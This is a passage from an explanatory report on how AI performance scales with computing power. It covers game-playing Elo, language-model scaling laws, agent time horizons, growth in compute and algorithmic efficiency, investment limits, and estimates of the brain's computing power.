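so the 242 points that Thompson and colleagues found for chess multiply the odds by 10^0.605, or about 4. Ten times the computing makes the odds four times as good, and a hundred times makes them 16 times as good. In formula, the odds grow as computing power to the power 0.6. What is logarithmic in Elo is thus a power law in odds, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out for game-playing programs in general. With Rebel's 120 points per tenfold increase, the odds only double.

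A straight-line fit to the weather data implies that nine more tenfold increases in computing power would bring the three-day forecast error to zero, which can't be right. The team also fitted a power law, in which each tenfold increase removes 8% of the remaining error. It explains 92% of the variation, compared with 94% for the straight line, and that difference is too small to choose between them. The team's power-law fits for chess and Go mean much less, because they use the logarithm of the Elo rating, so adding a constant to every rating would change the exponent.

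The most controlled study of a game is Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing itself. He varied the size of the networks, the length of training and the size of the board, then had the trained networks play each other in about 700 million games. Each tenfold increase in training computation added 500 Elo points, until the program played perfectly.

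A Hex player with twice its opponent's computing wins about two thirds of the games. Jones notes that the same thing happens in a much simpler contest, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time. He thinks Hex players may in effect be choosing the best strategy from a pool whose size is proportional to their computing, though he acknowledges that the match may be a coincidence.

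Harder problems shifted the curve without changing its slope. Each step up in board size, say from 7×7 to 8×8, meant that perfect play required seven times as much computing. Computing used for training could also replace computing used during play. With ten times as much training, a player could search about one-fifteenth as much at each move and still play equally well.

### How slowly the errors of language models fall

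A language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that did come next, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a correct prediction made with certainty has a loss of zero. Developers train a model to lower its average loss.

In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this average falls as a power law when developers divide the computing well between model size and training:

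L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is the training computation and C₀ a constant. The pattern held over several orders of magnitude. Because 10^−0.05 is 0.89, ten times the computing lowers the loss by 11%. The table applies the formula to a model that starts with a loss of 3. The last column gives the probability, averaged geometrically, that the model assigns to the correct token.

| Training computation | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
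|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 12.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 22% |

Halving the loss takes a millionfold increase in computing, or 20 doublings. A developer with a fixed budget who relied only on the 49% yearly improvement in AI chips' price-performance would wait 35 years for that increase. If computing instead grew fivefold a year, as it does in actual training runs, the increase would take less than nine years.

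The choice of scale matters here as well. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.33 per token, or 11%. Over a passage of 100 tokens this adds up to 33, so the model gives the whole passage a probability e³³ times as high, which is more than a hundred trillion times. Neither figure measures how much better the model has become.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised the law after training more than 400 models:

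L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network, and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it is trained on more text. E is a floor that reflects how unpredictable language is, and no amount of computing can lower it. Suppose the floor is 1.7 and a model has a loss of 2.0. If ten times the computing removes 30% of the part above the floor, the loss falls by only 0.09, or 4.5%.

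The revision also changed how developers used their computing. For ten times as much computing, Kaplan's team had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size of the earlier Gopher, on more than four times as much text, with the same total computing. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. The gains from computing described by the 2020 law therefore partly reflected an inefficient split between model size and text.

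Recent work treats the 2022 formula as a useful approximation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the formula's original 245 data points and found that more flexible statistical methods predicted held-out results better, and that the exponent for model size seems to change with size. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes that the formula assumes the model trains on each piece of text only once, whereas developers often repeat their data. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) adds that with enough computing, the floor makes up most of the loss, so the formula no longer helps to choose between designs. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), no one knows for certain why the loss follows a power law.

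Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that C in these laws is best read as an abstract amount of work, regardless of how efficiently real machines do it. The law then determines how many times the work must double for a given improvement, but the cost of each doubling depends on chips and programs. On this reading, steady progress requires efficiency to keep doubling, which makes the price trends since 2005 more important.

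### Computing spent while answering

Developers can also use more computing after a model is trained, by letting it reason longer, try several solutions or revise its work. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this improves results on 14 open-ended problems, such as writing faster GPU code or packing shapes tightly. A program scores every attempt, so the best result so far is always known. They gave four AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own), including Claude Code and Codex, up to 100 million tokens per problem.

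As a yardstick they used the crudest strategy available, which is to start afresh each time and keep the best attempt. Its returns follow from a short calculation. If one side makes n attempts and the other m, all equally likely to be the best, the first side has the best one with probability n / (n + m). The odds are n to m, and the Elo difference is

400 · log₁₀(n / m)

Ten times as many attempts always add exactly 400 points, whatever the problem. This is the same random-number contest that Jones compared with Hex.

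At first, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget because they learned from their earlier attempts. All of them later slowed down, and at the largest budgets every agent was gaining less than 400 with all problems pooled. By then, starting over helped more than continuing. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens over three sessions beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short sessions by 355.

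Liu and colleagues compared the agents with people by scoring old submissions from a programming contest that lasted for days alongside the agents' work. The agents levelled off within a day, while the best human contestants kept improving and overtook them. They conclude that people go on learning about a problem in a way that current agents don't. The direct comparison covers few tasks, and it uses elapsed time for both sides, although an agent gets through far more text in an hour than a person does. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent with a hundred times the budget will achieve what a person would in a hundred times the hours.

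The simple strategy also requires a way to identify the best attempt. An automatic score makes this easy even with a thousand attempts, but otherwise someone has to recognise the best one, which can be as hard as producing it.

### Fourteen points a year, or a doubling every few months

The two best-known measures of overall AI progress seem to show different patterns of growth. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, follows the straight line described earlier, rising 14 to 15 points a year. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. This horizon has grown exponentially. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put its doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019. Later estimates by the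 UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are close to four months.

The index and the time horizon can both be right. From GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5 (August 2025), the index rose from about 126 to 150, while the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 214, nearly six doublings. A doubling of the horizon therefore corresponded to about four points on the index. If the index rises 14 or 15 points a year, that implies the horizon doubles about every three and a half months, in line with METR's estimates.

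The reason is much the same as with Elo. Epoch AI's statistical model places systems and benchmarks on one scale, where the distance between them determines the odds of success. METR's method is similar, but it places tasks on a scale by the logarithm of the time people need for them, then converts the result back into minutes. The index is comparable to an Elo rating and the time horizon to the odds.

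An index point has no meaning outside the index, so nobody can say whether the step from 140 to 150 is as large in practice as the step from 150 to 160. Hours are easier to interpret, but METR's tasks are mostly about software and have clear criteria for success, unlike much ordinary work. A 50% success rate is also too low for many uses. In March 2026 METR corrected an assumption in its model, which lowered its estimates of recent systems' time horizons by up to 20%.

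METR's larger problem is a shortage of long tasks. In May 2026 it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The evidence for exponential growth therefore extends only to about that length, and it is uncertain whether the trend has continued since.

Neither series isolates the effect of computing. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year, while the computation used in leading training runs grows about fivefold. If training computation were the only cause, each doubling of it would somewhat more than double the time horizon. But better algorithms and longer reasoning also contributed, so the effect of computing alone must be smaller.

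### Are these returns poor?

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the smooth scaling curves prove the returns to computing are predictable but poor. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the 2020 scaling law implies that the computing required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the computing it needs grows that steeply. The visible improvements from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much computing, which people in most fields would see as a sign of failure. Better algorithms reduce the computing required by a constant factor each year, but Ord argues that they don't change how steeply it grows with accuracy.

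*Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a short note on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, argues that people misuse the term "diminishing returns". Returns under a power law of this kind have always diminished, so the term should mean that results have become worse than the law predicts. By that standard, it does not apply to a model that needs ten times the computing for an 11% lower loss, because the law predicts that result.

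A more substantial reply is that loss is the wrong measure, since a small fall in error can bring a large gain in useful work. Long tasks are the usual example. Suppose an agent must complete 100 steps and has a 1% chance of failing at each. It finishes 37% of the time. If the failure rate falls to 0.5%, it finishes 61% of the time, and the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success doubles from about 69 to 138. Ord has himself suggested a model of this kind, according to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person.

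But the long-task argument only partly explains the growth in time horizons. If an agent fails at a constant rate during a task, halving that rate only doubles its time horizon. If failures had become rarer only as fast as the loss fell in the 2020 law, doubling the horizon would have taken a millionfold increase in computing. The horizon grew 60-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which means the failure rate fell about 60-fold. Developers must therefore have reduced failures on real tasks far faster than errors in predicting text. Training on the tasks themselves and longer reasoning probably both contributed, as did the loss having a floor that is unrelated to an agent's mistakes.

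Ord accepts that practical benefits may grow much faster than the technical measures. A system that could do half of all human work would be worth spending an enormous amount on, even if each improvement cost more than the last. He also grants that progress over time has been impressive, because developers have multiplied their spending so quickly. The concern about poor returns then becomes how long they can keep doing so. The evidence from language models and games supports his claim that a fixed percentage improvement in the usual scores takes a large multiple of computing. Time horizons better support the opposing view, though they can't show how much of the gain would have come from more computing alone.

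Today's poor returns on computing also leave room for a sudden change. Ord notes that people learn to think without reading the entire internet, which means much more efficient ways of learning must be possible. If someone found one, they could run it immediately in data centers already built for the inefficient methods.

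## Chips, money and algorithms: what drives the growth of AI training

Better chips explain only part of the fivefold yearly growth in training computation. Speed per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year, and dividing five by 1.49 leaves a factor of about 3.4, most of which comes from increased spending. Better algorithms add a separate gain by letting developers get more out of each operation.

### Where the fivefold growth comes from

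The physical computation in a training run is the product of four factors:

C = M × P × U × T

The compute used in a training run is M × P × U × T, where M is the value of the chips used, P their peak speed per dollar, U the share of peak speed the program reaches, and T the length of the run. The yearly growth factors of these quantities multiply in the same way. Epoch AI estimates from 38 models that the length of leading runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. With compute growing 5-fold a year and P growing 1.49-fold, that leaves growth of 5 / (1.49 × 1.4), or about 2.4-fold a year, for M and U together.

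| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per dollar | 1.49-fold | 25% |
| Length of the run | 1.4-fold | 21% |
| Value of the chips, and better use of them | 2.4-fold | 54% |
| Training computation | 5-fold | 100% |

Better use of the chips can't account for much of the last row, since U can't exceed 100%. A rise from 30% to 45% over five years would add about 8% a year. Lower-precision arithmetic may also contribute. The price series adjusts for precision but a count of FLOP doesn't, so when a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, the extra computation appears in the last row.

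Epoch AI also reports that the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. The cost of a run depends on both the chips and how long they are in use, so its growth should roughly equal the product of the last two factors, and it does (2.4 × 1.4 = 3.4). This agreement supports the estimates but doesn't prove them, because the price series starts only in 2023.

The trend in training computation has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold over 5.7 years. Over the same period, price-performance growth of 49% a year multiplies the computing a fixed budget buys by only about ten. A 2020 forecast that predicted chip prices perfectly but assumed nothing else would change would therefore have been too low by a factor of about a thousand.

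The length of runs will probably be the first factor to stop growing. Suppose a developer wants a finished model by a certain date. Starting T years earlier gives T years of computing, but it also commits the developer to older chips and algorithms. If these improve at a combined continuous rate g, the run achieves an amount proportional to

T · e^(−g·T)

which is largest when T = 1/g. With chips improving 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, the rates Epoch AI uses, g is ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.4. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Leading runs would reach it around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, growth in training computation would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips even faster. Faster progress in algorithms would bring the limit closer, since waiting would then pay off more.

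### How well the fivefold figure describes 2026

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold a year for the growth in training compute. The interval covers the statistical error in the trend, but the bigger problem is that companies have stopped publishing how much compute they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says in a note that it has little data on closed models after early 2025. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is still Grok 4's, from July 2025. If the trend had continued, the largest run of November 2026 would be more than eight times that size, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

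Developers have more chips. Based on the electric power of OpenAI's data centers, Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is about fourfold growth a year. But final training runs account for only a minority of companies' spending on computing for research, and serving customers takes a lot more computing, so a company's largest run may not grow as fast as its supply of chips. Fivefold growth in 2026 is therefore an extrapolation and could easily be too high.

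### Measuring an algorithm by the computing it saves

If a new training method reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, researchers count it as a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by this gain. A run with five times the computation and a method three times as efficient has 15 times the effective compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the gain from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let both the size of the model and the amount of text count for more each year:

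L = A / (N · e^(a·t))^α + B / (D · e^(b·t))^β

Here t is the year of publication, and a and b are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters N and the effective amount of training text D. The formula omits the floor E because it couldn't be estimated reliably from the data. The fit implies that the computation needed for a given loss halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. The 95% interval is five to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Growth in computation still contributed more to progress than better methods did.

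The estimate's weak point is its assumption that everyone has equally good methods at any given time. In practice, the companies with the most chips often also have the best algorithms, which makes the two effects hard to separate with a statistical fit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by Anson Ho, cites Parker Whitfill's critique that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

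Later work mostly gives higher numbers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a single scale, so that models count as equal if they have the same general ability instead of the same loss. They describe their estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. In 2026, Ho reviewed studies of pre-training (the long first stage of training, on large amounts of text), whose estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own guess, which includes later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

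Some of this spread arises because the estimates measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from what users pay to reach a given benchmark score. For open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it attributes a threefold yearly gain to algorithms. This figure is similar to the 2024 estimate but doesn't confirm it, because it concerns the cost of running models, not training them.

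The highest estimates concern catching up, which means matching a result someone else has already achieved. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in December 2025, estimates how quickly the computation needed to train a model to a given benchmark score falls. One version of the analysis gives a median of 16-fold a year, and the author expects about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Catching up is easier than leading because a latecomer can train on the output of better models. Developers can also tune a model to the benchmark. Critics on LessWrong argued that the result depended on a few models, such as Grok 3, that had used an unusually large amount of computation for their ability. The author replied that score ranges without those models still show declines of 16-fold to 26-fold a year.

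A 20-fold yearly gain in catching up measures how quickly a capability spreads to developers with fewer chips, so multiplying it by five does not give the growth of the best model's effective compute.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The 2024 estimate amounts to a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, and it is hard to say which inventions produced it. To find out, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small modern language model, swapped one component at a time for an older one and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Most of the newer components reduced computation by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs (the usual network design before 2017) to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate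 gains. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they couldn't test, the total came to about 76.

The rest seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the target loss became lower. A short calculation shows why this matters. If the loss above the floor falls as C^(−α) with the old design and as C^(−β) with the new one, and β is larger, then the efficiency gain is proportional to

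C^(β/α − 1)

so it keeps growing as long as developers use more computation, even if nobody invents anything. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the switch to the early transformer was worth 352-fold. The 2022 correction to the balance between model size and text was worth another 3.7-fold, and everything else together only about 2.6-fold. The total is roughly 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Spread over the same 11 years, the 22,000-fold figure is 2.5-fold a year, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

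The result makes it hard to give a single rate of progress, because the rate depends on the baseline. The efficiency of up-to-date transformers grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because each year's models are larger, but stays at twice that of a plain transformer.

This evidence has a serious weakness, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP each and the conclusions are about runs 100,000 times as large. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data. Ho thinks better data may explain most of the recent gains, and he mentions DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates gains of only about 1.6-fold a year when both the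 data and the model size are held fixed.

If algorithmic progress depends on scale, small developers have seen much less of it than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives in ten years.

### How older algorithms improved

Algorithms outside AI show the same dependence on size, and the mathematics is exact for them. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to group algorithms into 113 families, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list. They compared the yearly improvement of 110 families with that of processors on the SPECint benchmark.

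| Size of the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand items | 18% | 6% |
| A million items | 30% | 15% |
| A billion items | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the families hardly improved, even on large problems. In some cases mathematicians had already found the best possible method. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone replaced a method whose running time grew exponentially with the size of the problem.

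A better algorithm helps more on larger problems. To find the nearest match to an item among n others, checking every one takes n steps, while a better method takes about log₂ n. The better method is 15 times as fast with a hundred items and nearly 4 million times as fast with a hundred million. Sherry and Thompson count only worst-case running times of methods that guarantee an exact answer. Neural networks offer no such guarantee, so the percentages don't carry over to AI.

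The irregular timing probably does carry over. The typical algorithm family had one or two improvements in its whole history, most of them large, with long gaps in between. A smooth curve of algorithmic progress usually averages over many families or, for language models, over many laboratories and a few big changes, so it is weak evidence that the next big change will arrive on schedule.

### How long spending can keep growing

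According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, an increase of 77%. Epoch AI expects worldwide investment in AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is almost 1% of world output, or the equivalent of 3% of US output.

The nearest limit on the growth of AI training is the companies' own finances. The large cloud companies already invest most of their operating profits. If a company invests 70% of its profit, and its investment grows by 70% a year while its profit grows by 20%, it will be investing almost all of its profit a year later. After that, it has to borrow, sell shares or slow the growth of its investment.

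Leading developers still have some room to grow faster than the industry, since OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and they quadruple their computing every year while the world's total triples, they would use about 80% of the total within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production.

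To keep computing growing fourfold a year at that stage, world spending on it would have to grow about 2.7-fold (4 / 1.49) every year. The table compares this with the recent growth in spending of 70% a year. Both columns start at 1% of world output in 2027 and assume that the world economy grows 5% a year in money terms.

| Year | AI investment as a share of world output, growing 70% a year | The same, growing 2.7-fold a year |
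|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1% | 1% |
| 2028 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 2029 | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| 2030 | 4.2% | 17% |
| 2031 | 6.9% | 43% |
| 2032 | 11% | 109% |

The figures in the right-hand column are hardly credible by 2030 and impossible by 2032, because total investment is only about a quarter of world output. Those in the left-hand column are extraordinary but not impossible. Either growth rate could last longer if AI made the economy grow much faster, and Epoch AI thinks fourfold growth could continue only if that happened.

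Current data center plans point to slower growth. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data center has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site overtakes Hyperion, the computing power of the largest site will have grown about 2.2-fold a year from late 2026.

### Who expects a slowdown, and what would remain

Toby Ord, who doubts the returns to computing partly because of its cost, wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He did not expect it sooner because large amounts of new computing were about to come online, engineers could still improve recent methods, and benchmarks that ignore cost would keep rising as developers spent more on each answer.

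In a forecast presented on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), Vladimir Nesov predicts that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Dividing the logarithm of fivefold annual growth by three to four gives growth of about 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold a year, close to what better chips would provide without any growth in spending. So a forecast based on chip prices alone might work quite well for the 2030s, although it failed badly for the years since 2020.

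The first of two arguments against this is that revenue will pay for continued growth. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from the company's building plans that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But The Information reports that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang of up to $50 billion for a gigawatt of data centers, and a total of almost $7 trillion if demand reaches the level McKinsey projects for 2030. Both could be right, since the strongest companies may find the money for several more years while smaller ones can't. But revenue can't keep tripling every quarter for long either, and the table above applies however the companies raise the money.

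The other argument is that algorithms will keep improving after spending levels off. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on LessWrong, multiplies a threefold yearly gain from algorithms by a 1.4-fold gain from hardware, so effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years even if investment stayed at a constant share of the economy. The strength of this argument depends almost entirely on how fast algorithms improve. The next table combines three of the estimates above with 1.49-fold yearly growth in price-performance, and assumes that spending and the length of training runs stop growing.

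| Yearly gain from algorithms | Tenfold growth in effective compute takes, at today's trend | After spending and run length level off |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 1.1 years | 2.6 years |
| 3-fold | 10 months | 1.5 years |
| 10-fold | 7 months | 10 months |

With tenfold gains the slowdown would be hard to notice, while with 1.6-fold gains progress would take more than twice as long. The figures in the table hold only if algorithms keep improving at the same rate once spending stops growing, and they may not, because some improvements depend on scale. In the calculation by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year when training computation grows about fourfold. If computation grew by only 49% a year, the advantage would grow by about 15% a year under the same formula. Researchers also need large experiments to find out which methods work at scale,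 so a shortage of chips could slow the invention of new methods too.

Ho wrote in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and he thought better data was the more likely explanation. If so, at least some gains from software don't need ever-larger training runs, which favours the optimists. But developers also spent heavily that year on data and on computing for experiments, so it was not a good test of progress on a fixed budget.

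## Estimates of the computing power of the brain, and the forecasts built on them

The argument that cheap computing will lead to runaway machines assumes that a machine will eventually have as much computing power as a human brain. A brain doesn't execute instructions, so researchers can only estimate how much computing a machine would need to do the same work. Published estimates range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations a second, according to AI Impacts (2015). If computing power doubles every two years, it takes more than a century to grow from the lowest estimate to the highest.

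### From the retina to 100 million MIPS

The best-known estimate is by Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*. He looked for a part of the brain whose job he already knew how to program, and chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. His estimate has four steps:

1. The retina has about 100 million neurons, but only about a million nerve fibres lead from it to the rest of the brain. Each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image.
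2. The retina processes about ten of these million-point images a second, so it makes about ten million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina. Matching the whole brain should therefore take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

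The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the least certain. The brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would have given a million MIPS. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) finds scaling factors between 1,000 and a million, depending on whether the comparison uses volume, neurons, synapses or energy. With Moravec's figure for the retina, these give 10¹² to 10¹⁵ instructions per second for the brain.

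Moravec's figure for the retina may be too low. According to Carlsmith, the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to different lighting and signals when something expected is missing. Neural networks that predict its output use roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, but they may use far more computing than the task requires.

Bostrom defends the scaling by arguing that evolution has probably optimized edge detection, a basic function, more than abstract thought. He therefore sees no reason to expect the cortex to use its neurons more efficiently than the retina does. He also reports that a similar estimate based on the early stages of hearing was 10¹⁴.

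Moravec's total allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second. He concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His estimate assumes very efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons. Engineers had such programs for edge detection, but not for planning or language use.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. The machine examined 200 million positions a second, and ordinary chess programs spent about 16,000 instructions on each position. Deep Blue therefore did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, or 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

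This check is weak, because a hundredth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible. The result also depends on the chess program. By hippke's estimate, a modern program could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary 1997 PC, which ran at a few hundred MIPS. By the same reasoning, Kasparov would have been using about a 300,000th of his brain.

### How much a brain stores

Moravec also estimated the brain's memory. Most of it probably lies in the synapses, the connections between neurons, whose strength changes with experience. Assuming one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, he got 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. That is one megabyte per MIPS, about the same ratio as in computers since the 1940s. A machine with this ratio can go through its whole memory in about a second.

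Moravec took the match as support for both figures, but the single byte per synapse was a guess. Theoretical models reviewed in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, allow between a quarter of a bit and five bits per synapse. The psychologist Thomas Landauer instead estimated from experiments that people learn about two bits per waking second, which adds up to 1.5 billion bits, or less than 200 megabytes, over a lifetime. His figure is about half a million times smaller than Moravec's, partly because it measures what people can be shown to remember rather than what their synapses could hold.

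A 2005 simulation shows why memory matters. Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, roughly the size of a human brain, on 27 ordinary processors. He lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connections, so his program regenerated them each time it needed them. One second of simulated activity took 50 days to compute. The wiring came from a formula instead of a real brain, so a faster machine would not have made the network a mind.

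### Counting synapses

Another common method multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron, the signals through each synapse per second, and the operations needed per signal.

| Estimate | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Signals per second | Operations per signal | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹¹ | 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹¹ | 5,000 | 100 | 5 | about 10¹⁷ |
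| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹¹ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

The biggest disagreement is about how often neurons fire. Bostrom assumed 100 signals a second, which is at least 100 times the rate Carlsmith considers most plausible. Bostrom treated his total as an upper bound because many neurons fire together and carry the same information. He used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower bound.

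The number of operations per signal depends on how much detail a simulation must copy. In a comparison cited by Sandberg and Bostrom, the Hodgkin–Huxley model of a neuron, which describes the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, takes 1,200 operations per millisecond. A simplified model by Izhikevich takes 13 and reproduces slightly more of the known firing behaviours.

Sandberg and Bostrom's report gives the requirements for emulating a particular brain at several levels of detail. Emulating a brain means copying it into software so closely that the copy behaves like the original. The last column shows the range between their faster and slower projections of computer prices.

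| What the emulation tracks | Operations per second | Memory in terabytes | Year when $1 million buys the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008–2023 |
| Individual neurons and their signals | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019–2042 |
| The electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033–2068 |
| The chemistry in each part | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2044–2087 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111–2201 |

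The inputs listed for individual neurons multiply to 10¹⁹, so the printed figure is probably too low by a factor of ten. Sandberg and Bostrom call all of these order-of-magnitude estimates "quite debatable". According to AI Impacts, participants in their workshop thought the most plausible levels were 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵, which span a factor of ten million. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) later combined computing needs with funding, scanning technology and neuroscience, and found a significant chance of brain emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all.

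### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the brain's computing power. He gives most weight to modelling the brain's mechanisms, which includes the synapse count above. As a cross-check, he estimated the computation needed per neuron. Models of when a neuron fires take between 100 and a million FLOP/s each, which again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. He expects learning to fit within this range too, because many of the processes involved are slow. Researchers have also trained a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron in detail. If every neuron takes as much computation as that network, a brain could take 10²¹ FLOP/s, far above this range.

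Moravec's approach is to copy a function, and Carlsmith also applies it to the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 needs about a billion operations per picture. People recognize about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that fully human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. Dividing 10¹² by those shares gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls these assumptions "very made-up".

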